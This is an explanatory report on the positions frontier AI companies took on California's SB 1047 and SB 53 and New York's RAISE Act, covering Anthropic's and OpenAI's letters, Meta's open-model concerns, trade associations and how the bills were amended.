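# What frontier AI companies said and did about SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act

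## The three bills and the ways a company takes a position

Frontier AI models are the largest and most capable general-purpose AI systems, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Between 2024 and 2026, lawmakers in California and New York debated three bills on the safety of these models. All three dealt with catastrophes, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or carrying out a large cyberattack with no human directing it. Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and signed a narrower successor, SB 53, a year later. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in December 2025. Congress had not settled on a national standard by then, so the two states were in practice setting the rules for the whole American industry, as Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill*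 (2025) reported.

Some of the companies that build frontier models wrote letters about these bills, one endorsed a bill outright, and others stayed out of the formal record. To interpret these actions correctly, readers need to know what each bill demanded and of whom, and how a legislature records who is for and against.

### The bills

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, in February 2024. It applied to developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and more than $100 million worth of computing power to train. The late version of the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) required developers to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". That term covered biological and similar weapons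 that cause mass casualties, and cyberattacks or autonomous crimes by a model that cause either mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. Before training started, the developer had to be able to shut the model down promptly and had to write a "safety and security protocol", a plan for finding and reducing catastrophic risks that is now usually called a safety framework. The developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and from 2026 it would have had to hire an outside auditor every year. If a violation caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could sue for up to 10 per cent of the cost of the training compute, or 30 per cent for a repeat violation. The attorney general could also ask a court for an injunction. How much power the bill should give the state to penalise or restrain a developer before any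 damage occurs, known as pre-harm enforcement, became a sticking point in the summer of 2024.

Newsom had until 30 September to act, as the law firm Pillsbury noted, and he vetoed the bill just before the deadline. In his veto message, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) reprinted, he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models and ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He then asked a group of academics and policy experts for a report on how to regulate frontier models, which they delivered in June 2025.

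SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, was Wiener's second attempt, built on that report. The committee's staff called its approach "very light-touch". The largest developers must publish and comply with a safety framework, and must publish a transparency report with each new model. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must alert the appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. The law protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger or a breach of the law. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The law does not require audits or ban the release of dangerous models. Newsom approved it on 29 September 2025, according to the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

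New York's RAISE Act has two texts. Both houses of the legislature passed the first on 12 June 2025. That version, preserved in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), required large developers to write and publish a safety protocol and to report safety incidents within 72 hours. It barred them from releasing a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Hochul signed that text on 19 December 2025, after the legislature had agreed to pass corrections the next year, which New Yorkers call a chapter amendment. In her approval message, quoted in Berman and Oberfield's *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI* (2025), she objected that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity".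 Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the corrections, which bring the law close to SB 53, became law on 27 March 2026 and that the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. For about three months, the law on the books differed from the one the governor had announced, so a company that praised "the RAISE Act" in December 2025 may well have been praising the announced version.

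### The companies and the thresholds

In these debates, a frontier developer is a company that trains the most powerful AI models. Five matter most here. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees, makes Claude. Google makes Gemini, and Elon Musk's xAI makes Grok. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, makes the Llama models and has let outsiders download them.

None of the bills names any of the five companies. Whether a bill covers a company depends on how much computation the company used to train its models and on how much money it spends or earns. When legislators took up SB 1047, the advocacy group Encode Justice, a co-sponsor, told the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) that no model meeting the bill's threshold publicly existed yet. The companies were therefore arguing about a law for their next models. Any of the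 five could expect to be covered once it spent $100 million on a single training run.

SB 53 keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but drops the training-cost test. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a "frontier developer" and must produce a short transparency report and notify the state of critical incidents. The heavier duties, including publishing a safety framework, apply only to "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Because affiliates count, Google and Meta pass the revenue test on advertising alone, so their status depends only on the size of their models. A company with a very large model but modest revenue would have only the lighter duties.

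In 2025 the United States Studies Centre, a research institute in Sydney, counted only three models above SB 53's thresholds and named OpenAI and xAI among their developers. Outsiders' counts are estimates, because developers seldom publish how much computation they used. Anthropic told legislators that the bill would govern companies like itself.

The June 2025 text of New York's RAISE Act applied to companies that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent over $100 million in total training such models. It also covered smaller models trained on a frontier model's output at a cost of more than $5 million. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, named Google, OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies the bill would cover. The same rule would have covered Meta and xAI. The final version uses California's thresholds.

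### Letters, and what they ask for

A company takes its clearest position by writing to the legislature in its own name. Before a bill's hearing in California, committee staff publish an analysis that quotes from the letters on each side and ends with a register of positions under up to four headings: support, support if amended, opposition, and oppose unless amended. "Support if amended" means that the organisation does not back the bill as written but will if the author makes stated changes, so shortening it to "support" misstates the position. In June 2024, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, was listed under "support if amended" for SB 1047, while BSA, a software industry association, was listed under "oppose unless amended". Neither backed the bill as written, but they differed in what they promised to do if their changes were made, and to some extent in tone.

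No frontier developer appears on California's June 2024 register for SB 1047. The September 2025 register for SB 53 lists Anthropic as a supporter but does not list OpenAI, Google, Meta or xAI.

A committee register lists only the positions received by the time it is compiled, though. Anthropic and OpenAI both wrote letters on SB 1047 later in the summer of 2024, too late for the June analysis. Committee registers also leave out letters sent to a governor after a bill has passed, which the public usually sees because the sender publishes them or a reporter obtains them. Positions can also become outdated as a bill changes, so a letter has to be read alongside the version its writer had. Between two hearings in the same committee, SB 53 lost its audit requirement, its revenue threshold rose from $100 million to $500 million, and its maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million. The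 last amendments went into print only days before the September hearing, and the staff warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions.

Many requests on these bills concern how they fit with other laws. Some ask for harmonization, which means making state rules match each other, or match federal or EU rules, so that a company meets one set of duties. Some ask for deemed compliance, in which the state treats a company as having met its law because the company has joined some other framework. That framework could be a testing agreement with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that tests frontier models by agreement with their developers. It could also be the EU Code of Practice, a voluntary code that makers of general-purpose models can use to show that they meet the EU's AI Act. SB 53 has a small provision of this type, which lets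 the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with an equally strict federal rule in place of the state's own incident reporting.

Preemption, the bluntest of these requests, is a federal law or action that overrides state laws on the same subject. President Trump moved toward preemption on 11 December 2025, eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, with an executive order that told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). OpenAI has its own term, reverse federalism, for a route in which states pass matching laws that Congress can later turn into a national standard.

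These requests make it hard to count which companies were for regulation. A company can sincerely call for binding federal rules and oppose every state bill on that ground, or it can prefer federal rules and support a state bill anyway. Anthropic did the latter in its letter on SB 53, writing that frontier safety was "ideally addressed at the federal level" but that AI progress would not wait for Washington.

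### Endorsements and silence

A company can also endorse a bill publicly, in a blog post or an executive's statement. These statements don't use the legislature's fixed categories, so their exact wording matters. Welcoming a bill's goals or general approach commits a company to much less than asking the governor to sign it. An endorsement before the final vote can help a bill pass and may annoy the company's allies, while praise after the bill is signed carries almost no risk.

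Silence is the hardest to interpret. A company missing from a register may have no view, may not want to be seen opposing a safety law, or may have made its case in a private meeting, which usually leaves no public record. Berman and Oberfield, for example, described "vigorous negotiations" over the RAISE Act before Hochul signed it. The texts before and after the negotiations show what changed, but not who asked for each change.

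### Trade associations

Much of the recorded opposition came from trade associations, which companies pay to represent them. The June 2024 register for SB 1047 lists 21 organisations that opposed the bill outright or unless amended. Most are trade associations, and a few, such as the California Land Title Association and the Flasher Barricade Association, have no evident connection with AI. The California Chamber of Commerce had written on behalf of a coalition, and groups like these probably just added their names.

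Such letters are weak evidence of what Google or Meta itself thinks. An association writes for its whole membership, which may include frontier developers, their customers and their smaller competitors, and readers can rarely tell from the letter which members asked for it or whether any objected.

The trade associations made arguments that suited different companies. In 2024 the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, complained that SB 1047 would entrench the largest AI companies. A year later the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet jointly complained that SB 53 exempted small developers, even though their models could be just as dangerous. The largest companies would have had little reason of their own to make the first argument, and start-ups would have had little reason to make the second. Neither argument can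 safely be attributed to a particular member.

An association's letters are still some evidence of its members' positions, because a large member that strongly disagreed could have tried to stop the letter or said publicly that it took a different view. Membership also lets a company benefit from opposition to a bill without signing anything, so its silence looks a little less neutral when its association is fighting the bill.

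### Lobbying and election money

Organisations that employ lobbyists have to file regular public reports, both in California and federally. The reports list total lobbying spending and the bills or subjects the lobbyists worked on, but not which side the company took or how much it spent on each bill. A filing that lists SB 53 is still good evidence that the company cared about the bill.

Election spending is better documented than the motives behind it. Much of the spending covered here went through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. Super PACs report their donors to the Federal Election Commission, and state committees report to their own states. Nonprofit groups that spend on politics generally do not have to name their donors, so some of the money can be untraceable.

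Even a fully disclosed donation shows only whom the donor wants to win or lose, and candidates hold views on many things besides AI. Linking the donation to a particular bill requires other evidence, such as the committee's stated purpose or its heavy spending against the bill's sponsor.

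## Anthropic's two letters on SB 1047

By July 2024 SB 1047 had passed the state Senate and was before the Assembly Appropriations Committee, which had to approve it before the whole Assembly could vote. On 23 July Anthropic (2024) sent the committee's chair, Buffy Wicks, a seven-page letter requesting many changes. Wiener adopted some of them in August. On 21 August Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Governor Newsom with the company's view of the amended bill.

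### The July letter

Hank Dempsey, Anthropic's state and local policy lead, headed the letter "support if amended" and wrote that Anthropic "does not support SB 1047 in its current form". He committed the company to supporting the bill if the legislature made every change on his list. If it made only some of them, Anthropic "may or may not" support it. Axios' *Anthropic weighs in on California AI bill* (2024) broke the news of the letter two days later.

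Dempsey was writing about the 3 July text (LegiScan, *Bill Text*, 2024), which was stricter than the final version in several ways. A developer's safety and security protocol had to provide "reasonable assurance" that the company would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A senior executive had to certify compliance every year, under penalty of perjury, to the Frontier Model Division, a new state office that would also write guidance on good practice. The attorney general could seek a fine for any violation, even if nobody had been hurt. For the cheapest model the bill covered, a first fine could reach about $10 million.

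Anthropic nevertheless wanted to keep what Dempsey called the bill's "safety core". He meant that frontier companies should have a safety plan, tell the public honestly how it works, and have an incentive to make it effective. He argued that the private sector lacks adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks by itself, and that the duty would not be too burdensome. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already written such plans, and 16 companies had promised at a summit in Seoul that May to publish theirs. Anthropic had applied its own plan, the Responsible Scaling Policy, to two product launches and found the burden reasonable. Companies rarely tell legislators that they can live with a new legal duty, which gives the claim some weight. But Anthropic was already doing this work, so the duty would have fallen harder on competitors that had no plan.

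### The objections and the deterrence proposal

Anthropic objected mainly to what it called broad pre-harm enforcement. Dempsey argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. Anthropic's leaders, including Amodei, had spent months drafting the Responsible Scaling Policy, and the first attempt to apply it to a product "uncovered many ambiguities". If the state set standards at this stage and fined companies for missing them, it might well set the wrong ones.

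That experience is good evidence that a company's first plan will have faults. It is weaker evidence against penalties before harm occurs, because the July text already let companies revise their plans and required yearly reviews. Anthropic and the legislators behind the bill mainly disagreed about who should judge whether a plan was good enough.

The objection to the Frontier Model Division follows from this, since the state needs an office to write standards mainly if it means to enforce them. Dempsey called the division's mandate broad and vague and said the division would have no firsthand experience of building frontier models. He thought it could harm start-ups and independent developers as well as large companies.

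Dempsey also objected to provisions that did little to prevent catastrophes, including some of the labour provisions and a duty to publish uniform prices for access to models and computing power. Another was a rule that cloud companies check the identity and purpose of customers renting enough computing power to train a frontier model. He said this rule duplicated federal requirements.

Anthropic proposed replacing pre-harm enforcement with what it called deterrence. Any company training a model that cost more than $100 million would have to write and publish a safety plan, but the state would not prescribe or enforce its contents. Before any harm occurred, the state would mostly check that the company had published its plan and had not misrepresented whether it was following it. If a catastrophe then happened, a court would consider the quality of the plan in deciding whether the company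 had taken reasonable care. If the plan fell short of best practice in a way that materially contributed to the catastrophe, the company would share liability even if somebody else had misused the model. Knowing this in advance would give companies a reason to write good plans. Dempsey thought this should appeal even to people who doubted the risks, because they could skip precautions "at their own peril".

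Dempsey knew he had to defend the liability, because the law does not usually blame the maker of a tool for what a criminal does with it. If a terrorist used a laptop to plan an attack, he wrote, courts would rightly not hold the manufacturer responsible, because it had no realistic way to prevent the misuse. An AI model is different because its developer can, at least in principle, train it to refuse to help with destructive acts. Dempsey concluded that developers have a duty to investigate catastrophic uses of their models and to take reasonable measures to prevent them.

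The comparison makes a decent case for liability. By the same reasoning, if a developer can prevent misuse by training its model properly, a regulator could reasonably ask before release whether it has done so, which Anthropic did not want. Deterrence also has a familiar weakness with very large disasters, since the damages could exceed everything the company owns. And a company convinced that its model is safe will not be much deterred by the threat of damages.

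The remaining requests were narrower. Anthropic wanted 15 days to report a safety incident instead of 72 hours, because it thought a short deadline would distract the people dealing with the incident. It wanted a fine-tuned model (an existing model trained further) to count as new only if the extra training cost at least $10 million or 10 per cent of the original's cost, whichever was greater. It wanted contractors removed from the whistleblower rules, which as drafted seemed to cover "anything from data labelers to food vendors". The July text allowed a court to order a model's deletion. Anthropic instead proposed "full securing", in which the company would delete all but a minimal number of copies and keep those under high security.

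### What the legislature changed

The committee passed the bill on 15 August with substantial amendments. Wiener told TechRepublic, in *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*, that the amendments did "not reflect 100% of the changes requested by Anthropic" but that he had accepted a number of "very reasonable" ones. Nathan Calvin explained the amendments in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. The table compares Anthropic's main requests with the final text that both houses passed, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024).

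| Anthropic's request | Final bill | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Before harm, act only against companies that lack a plan, ignore it or lie about it, or that pose an imminent catastrophic risk | Main fines only for violations that cause harm or an imminent threat; court orders for any violation | Partly met |
| Make the plan's quality a factor in judging reasonable care | One of four factors, "relevant but not conclusive" | Met |
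| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Division gone; some of its powers pass to the Government Operations Agency | Partly met |
| Publish an edited plan instead of filing it with a new agency | Company publishes an edited plan; attorney general gets a copy and may see the full one | Mostly met |
| Drop the uniform pricing rule | Dropped | Met |
| Drop references to perjury | Dropped | Met |
| Replace deletion of a model with "full securing" | No mention of deletion as a remedy | Largely met |
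| Count a fine-tuned model as new above $10 million or 10 per cent of the original's cost, whichever is greater | $10 million, plus a minimum amount of computation | Partly met |
| Take contractors out of the whistleblower rules | Contractors still covered, but they may use the developer's reporting process | Partly met |
| Protect only whistleblowing about the safety plan | Also protects reports of other breaches and of unreasonable risk | Not met |
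| Drop checks on cloud customers | Kept | Not met |
| Allow 15 days to report incidents | 72 hours | Not met |
| Exclude military and intelligence operations from "critical harm" and drop its catch-all category | No such exclusion; catch-all kept | Not met |

Anthropic's request on fines is marked "partly met" because the legislature limited fines more than Anthropic had asked. Anthropic's list would still have let the state act against a company simply for having no plan or for lying about it. The final text ruled out the large fines even in those cases, unless the violation had caused harm or an imminent threat.

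The final bill, however, dropped a limit on court orders. Under the July text, a judge could order a company to modify, shut down or delete a model only if the model had already caused harm or posed an imminent risk. Calvin presented the change as bringing the bill into line with ordinary California law, under which courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury. Court orders would therefore still have been hard to get, but the attorney general could have gone to court over any breach of the bill.

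The Government Operations Agency took over the Division's power to change the computing threshold and issue non-binding guidance. It could also write binding rules for auditors, whom the Division could only have advised. The Division's supervisory board remained and grew from five members to nine. Anthropic had suggested that the agency replace the Division, but only to raise the threshold over time.

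The gap between Anthropic's proposed threshold for fine-tuned models and the final one would have grown as training became more expensive. For an original model that cost $100 million, both thresholds would have been $10 million. For one that cost $1 billion, Anthropic's would have been $100 million.

### The August letter

Amodei's letter to Newsom (Anthropic, 2024) addressed the version of SB 1047 printed two days earlier. The legislature amended the bill again the day after the letter, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024), so the letter does not cover the last changes. Amodei described the bill as "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". He thought it had improved so much that "its benefits likely outweigh its costs", but added, "we are not certain of this".

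He thought the bill's largest benefit was that it would require companies to adopt safety plans and be honest about them. Some companies had no plan, others had been vague about theirs, and nothing stopped a company from making misleading statements about its own tests. He also welcomed that the bill tied a company's liability to the quality of its plan, and he expected it to push companies to invest in the science of reducing risk. He thought companies like Anthropic could probably comply.

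Amodei's concerns were mostly about the pre-harm enforcement that remained in the bill. Outside auditors would have to check compliance every year with everything in the bill, including the open-ended duty to take "reasonable care". Because a state agency would write the auditors' rules, he feared that audits might become another way for the state to dictate safety practices, although his best understanding was that they would not. He called the attorney general's power to seek injunctions "a vector for overreach". He also listed requests about cloud customers, incident reports and whistleblowers that the legislature had not met. He thought the burdens would be manageable if the state applied the law judiciously.

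Much of the letter is about regulation in general. Amodei thought AI could enable serious misuse in as little as one to three years, and he took a state law seriously because he doubted that Congress would act in time. He wanted rules flexible enough to change with the technology. He thought detailed rules like those for aircraft and cars might make sense once the industry had matured, perhaps in two to three years. On these estimates, the danger could arrive before the detailed rules, and in the meantime the public would be relying on published plans and the companies' fear of liability. Amodei argued that companies were better placed than most others to work out which precautions were effective. That was probably true in 2024, but it also left the judgement with the people who had most to gain from releasing a model.

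### Whether the letter was an endorsement

Amodei's letter to Newsom did not endorse SB 1047 or ask him to sign it. It described what the government should do "if SB 1047 were signed into law" and offered principles for regulation whether or not the state adopted the bill. McKay's *Anthropic Signals Cautious Support for California's AI Bill* reported that Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, shared the letter on social media and wrote that it "isn't an endorsement but rather a view of the costs and benefits". Anthropic's July promise of support did not apply, because it depended on the legislature making every change the company had requested.

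Many people counted Anthropic as a supporter anyway. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* reported that the company had "announced its support", and Fortune (2024) listed it among the big names in AI that supported the bill. Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose author backed the bill, wrote that Anthropic had "dithered" and then "ultimately came out in support". The mistake is understandable, because Anthropic's chief executive gave the governor a reason to sign by telling him, while the legislature was still deciding, that the bill was probably worth its costs. Anthropic must have known how people would read the letter, but it fell well short of asking the governor to sign.

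Anthropic's later conduct fits this reading. When it did back a bill, SB 53 in 2025, it opened its announcement by saying that it was "endorsing" the bill. In the same post, it complained of the "prescriptive technical mandates" that had "plagued" the previous year's effort. KQED reported in 2025 that Clark had praised SB 1047 as "a promising first step", but that praise commits the company to very little.

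### Did Anthropic save the bill or weaken it?

On the favourable account, Anthropic took a strict bill with little chance of becoming law and made it passable. Senator Scott Wiener said the amendments addressed the "core concerns" of Anthropic and many others in the industry, and thirteen days after the committee vote the Assembly passed the bill 49 to 15, according to his office's *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*. Christian Grose, a political scientist at the University of Southern California, said in the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024) that some of the changes might make passage more likely.

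This is plausible but hard to prove. The Senate had already passed a stricter version, and nobody can say how the Assembly would have voted on the July text. Anthropic also wasn't the only one asking for changes. Calvin credited industry, academic and open-source groups, and wrote that both start-ups and larger companies had complained about the pricing rule.

The amendments also failed to win over several prominent opponents. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the improvements on 19 August but still saw "substantial problems" with the bill. Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI told the Los Angeles Times that the changes were "more about optics than substance" and did little for academics and open-source developers. OpenAI opposed the amended bill in a letter dated the same day as Amodei's.

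Newsom vetoed the bill despite whatever help Anthropic gave it. He objected that the bill singled out the largest models, and none of Anthropic's requests would have addressed that. If anything, they could have narrowed the bill further, since Anthropic wanted the state to be able to raise the threshold and cover fewer models.

Critics said Anthropic took away the state's ability to act before a disaster. Consumer Watchdog, a California advocacy group, complained that Anthropic's changes had loosened developers' legal liability because the attorney general, who could previously have sued for negligence before a catastrophe, could now only seek an injunction. Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions* also attributed the loss of that power to Anthropic, and Zeff (2024), in *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote*, reported that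 the state would have less power over AI companies. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, had criticized the July proposals more strongly, comparing them to banning the US drug regulator from requiring clinical trials.

The critics are right that the state lost something useful, because a fine for careless practice works before anything has gone wrong. By the time a threat is "imminent" it may be too late, and the state would have to prove in court that the threat was imminent.

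But the final bill still let the state act before harm occurred, so the claim that it could not is wrong. The attorney general could still ask a court to stop the release of a dangerous model, and fines remained available for imminent threats. The legislature brought the first compulsory audits forward from 2028 in the July text to 2026. Amodei complained about injunctions and audits, which he would hardly have done if the state had lost its power to act early.

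The criticism fits the July letter better, since its proposal would have barred the state from judging the contents of a company's plan until after a catastrophe. Even that proposal had an exception, though. Dempsey's summary limits enforcement before harm occurs to "honesty and transparency", but his detailed list also lets the state act on "imminent, catastrophic risks to public safety".

Some of the suspicion of Anthropic came from its membership in TechNet, a trade association that opposed SB 1047. *What is up with Anthropic's public communications?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that Anthropic had recently joined. Membership is weak evidence of Anthropic's own view, but it means that while Anthropic was offering in its own name to support an amended bill, it belonged to a group that was campaigning against the bill.

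## OpenAI, Google, Meta and Elon Musk on SB 1047

On 21 August 2024, the day Amodei told Newsom that SB 1047 was probably worth its costs, OpenAI (2024) sent Senator Wiener a letter opposing it. Google and Meta had already sent him letters criticising the bill. Microsoft stayed officially neutral, and Amazon does not appear to have taken a position in its own name. On 26 August Elon Musk, who ran xAI, broke with most of the industry by saying that California should probably pass the bill.

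### OpenAI's letter

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, headed the letter "oppose" and copied it to Newsom and the members of the Assembly, who were about to vote. OpenAI also emailed a copy to PYMNTS, which quoted it in *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*. Kwon said OpenAI and Wiener's staff had been talking for several months. According to Lovely's *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (2024), the company had taken no public position until mid-August, when a spokeswoman criticised the bill in the New York Times.

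Kwon supported the bill's aim of making sure that companies develop and release frontier models safely. He first objected that the "critical harms" it was meant to prevent, such as those from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, are national security matters. The bill would make California's attorney general and a new state Board of Frontier Models responsible for them. He argued that the relevant experts are in the federal government, at the Commerce Department, the National Security Council, and the defence and intelligence agencies, and that states competing for these few people would spread their expertise more thinly.

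He also argued that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and weaken the United States against China, and that engineers would leave California for better opportunities. He said the federal government should therefore regulate frontier models, while states could deal with deepfakes and bias in hiring, and help to build data centres and power plants. Kwon compared AI to the telephone and the internet, which he said the federal government mainly regulates.

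### How well the argument holds up

Kwon's best point is about expertise, since federal weapons specialists have secret information that a state attorney general lacks. But under SB 1047, the company would test its own model and write a plan, an outside auditor would check whether it had complied, and a court would settle disputes, so state officials would not have to work out whether a model could help someone build a bomb. The bill also covered cyberattacks and crimes committed by autonomous models, which are not obviously federal matters.

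Senator Scott Wiener's office answered the national security argument in *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024) by citing endorsements from Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and the first director of the Pentagon's AI centre, and Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defence for nuclear, chemical and biological defence programmes. The endorsements show that some people who knew the federal system did not expect California to get in its way, though they don't settle who should regulate.

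Kwon gave no figures for the shortage of experts. The final bill's board would have had nine members, plus whatever staff the Government Operations Agency needed. California might well have hired a few people whom federal agencies wanted. But AI companies, including OpenAI, were competing for the same people with much higher salaries, and very likely did more to worsen the shortage than a small state office would have.

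The warning about a patchwork of state laws was a forecast about what other states would do, and so far it looks too pessimistic. By September 2026 California, New York and Illinois all had frontier safety laws, according to Senator Scott Wiener's office's *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, and New York had rewritten its law to resemble California's. The California and New York laws are milder than SB 1047, though, so they are little evidence of what would have happened if other states had copied the stricter bill.

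Kwon relied on Representative Zoe Lofgren for the claim that companies might leave. Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, represents much of Silicon Valley. She had written to Wiener on 7 August that companies might incorporate elsewhere or not release models in California. Her example, in the letter as House Science Committee Democrats published it, was Meta's decision not to release some advanced models in Europe. That is decent evidence that a company will sometimes withhold a product from a large market, but not that engineers or head offices will move.

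Wiener called the prediction that companies would leave California a "tired argument". SB 1047 applied to any company doing business in the state, so a company could not escape it by moving to Texas. He added that the industry had predicted an exodus over California's 2018 data privacy law and none had followed. By Newsom's count, California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, so it had a lot to lose. The Digital Insider's *OpenAI warns California's AI bill threatens US innovation* reported the one concrete sign of trouble, that OpenAI had paused the expansion of its San Francisco offices. Outsiders can't tell whether the pause was a real response to the bill or a way to pressure the legislature.

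Kwon also needed to show that Washington was acting, and he gave several examples. President Biden had issued an executive order on AI in 2023, OpenAI and other companies had made voluntary safety commitments to the White House, and OpenAI supported three bills in Congress. One would give congressional backing to the new US AI Safety Institute (later renamed CAISI), another would widen access to research resources, and the third would pay for AI education. As Kwon described them, none would have required a company to test a model before releasing it.

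The executive order was not a secure foundation either. Before Kwon wrote, The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) had noted that the Republican Party promised in July to repeal it, and President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. Wiener agreed that Congress would ideally handle the issue but doubted that it would. Events have supported his doubt, since the American laws that require frontier developers to publish safety plans are state laws. The comparison with the internet is also shaky, because California had passed its own laws on data privacy and net neutrality, and Wiener wrote the net neutrality law.

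Within days of Kwon's letter, which divided AI regulation between Washington and the states, OpenAI backed AB 3211, a California bill that would have required technology companies to label AI-generated content. Zvi Mowshowitz's *SB 1047 Final Takes and Also AB 3211* (2024), a long commentary by a blogger who supported SB 1047, treats this as a contradiction, because the labelling rules would also have bound companies far outside California. OpenAI could fairly reply that Kwon had listed deepfakes as a subject for the states. But a patchwork of fifty different labelling rules would probably cause more trouble than fifty requirements to write a safety plan. If OpenAI accepted that risk for AB 3211, its case against SB 1047 rested mostly on national security.

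Newsom vetoed the bill, but in his veto message he disagreed that California had no role in regulating AI's national security implications (Office of the Governor of California, 2024). He thought a California-only approach might well be warranted, especially if Congress did not act.

### Wiener's reply

Wiener replied to OpenAI's letter the same day, saying it was notable that the letter "doesn't criticize a single provision of the bill." This is nearly right. Kwon did criticize the provisions that gave the attorney general and the new board responsibility for catastrophic risks, but he did not object to any duty that the bill would have placed on OpenAI.

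Wiener went too far when he took this silence as an acknowledgement that the core duties were "reasonable and implementable", since companies leave things out of letters for many reasons. Mowshowitz suggested a better test: whether OpenAI would support an identical bill passed by Congress and enforced by federal agencies. Kwon didn't say. Anthropic had made this kind of conditional promise a month earlier, and if the state's involvement was really OpenAI's only objection, OpenAI had little to lose by doing the same. Its failure to do so is some evidence that it disliked more about the bill than Kwon mentioned. Two former OpenAI employees also criticised the letter publicly.

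### Meta and open models

Meta discussed the bill's contents in much more detail. In June 2024, when the bill still had its stricter "reasonable assurance" standard, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, sent Wiener a five-page letter expressing "significant concerns". The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* quotes his complaint that the bill was "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist". Governments and companies, he wrote, were still working out which benchmarks to use for the safety tests that the bill required. He also objected to "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", which he thought would close off one of the main ways for start-ups and small businesses to compete.

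The complaint about missing standards resembles Anthropic's view that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. SB 1047 dealt with the problem by letting each company choose its own tests and explain them in its safety plan. As Lovely pointed out, the bill also made clear that reasonable assurance did not mean certainty. Sherman still had a point, because a company could not know in advance whether a court would accept the tests it chose. But Wiener said in a report carried by the NZ Herald that the chief executives of Meta, Google and OpenAI had all volunteered for safety testing, so they presumably had some tests in mind.

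Open models mattered more to Meta than to its main competitors. Meta lets people download the weights of its Llama models, the numbers learned in training that determine how a model behaves. The Markup reported more than 300 million Llama downloads. Anyone with the weights can run the model privately and fine-tune it on new material, and Meta cannot monitor their use or take the copy back. OpenAI and Google kept the weights of their most powerful models on their own servers and could cut off a customer who misused a model.

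SB 1047 held the original developer responsible for some downloaded copies of its model. Under the June proposals, the developer had to guard against critical harm from unmodified copies and from copies that someone else had fine-tuned with fewer than 3 × 10²⁵ operations, almost a third of the computation that brought a new model under the bill. Above that level, whoever did the fine-tuning became the responsible developer.

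Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, who otherwise defended the bill strongly, were not sure that a developer could meet this duty. They cited a leak, which may not be reliable, that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that a language model processes. They also cited OpenAI's guidance that a model's behaviour starts to change after 50 to 100 fine-tuning examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. On these figures, a user could noticeably change a model with about one 65-millionth as much text as it was trained on, and the original developer would still be answerable for the result.

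A change in behaviour is very different from a new ability to make weapons. Still, the comparison weakens one argument for liability. Anthropic pointed out that a developer can train its model to refuse destructive requests, but if the model is open, someone else can train it to stop refusing.

The August amendments left this problem in place. The new $10 million threshold for fine-tuned models protected small companies that adapted Llama, but left Meta answerable for what those companies made. But the amendments also softened the duty to one of reasonable care, so Meta would have been at fault only if it had been careless.

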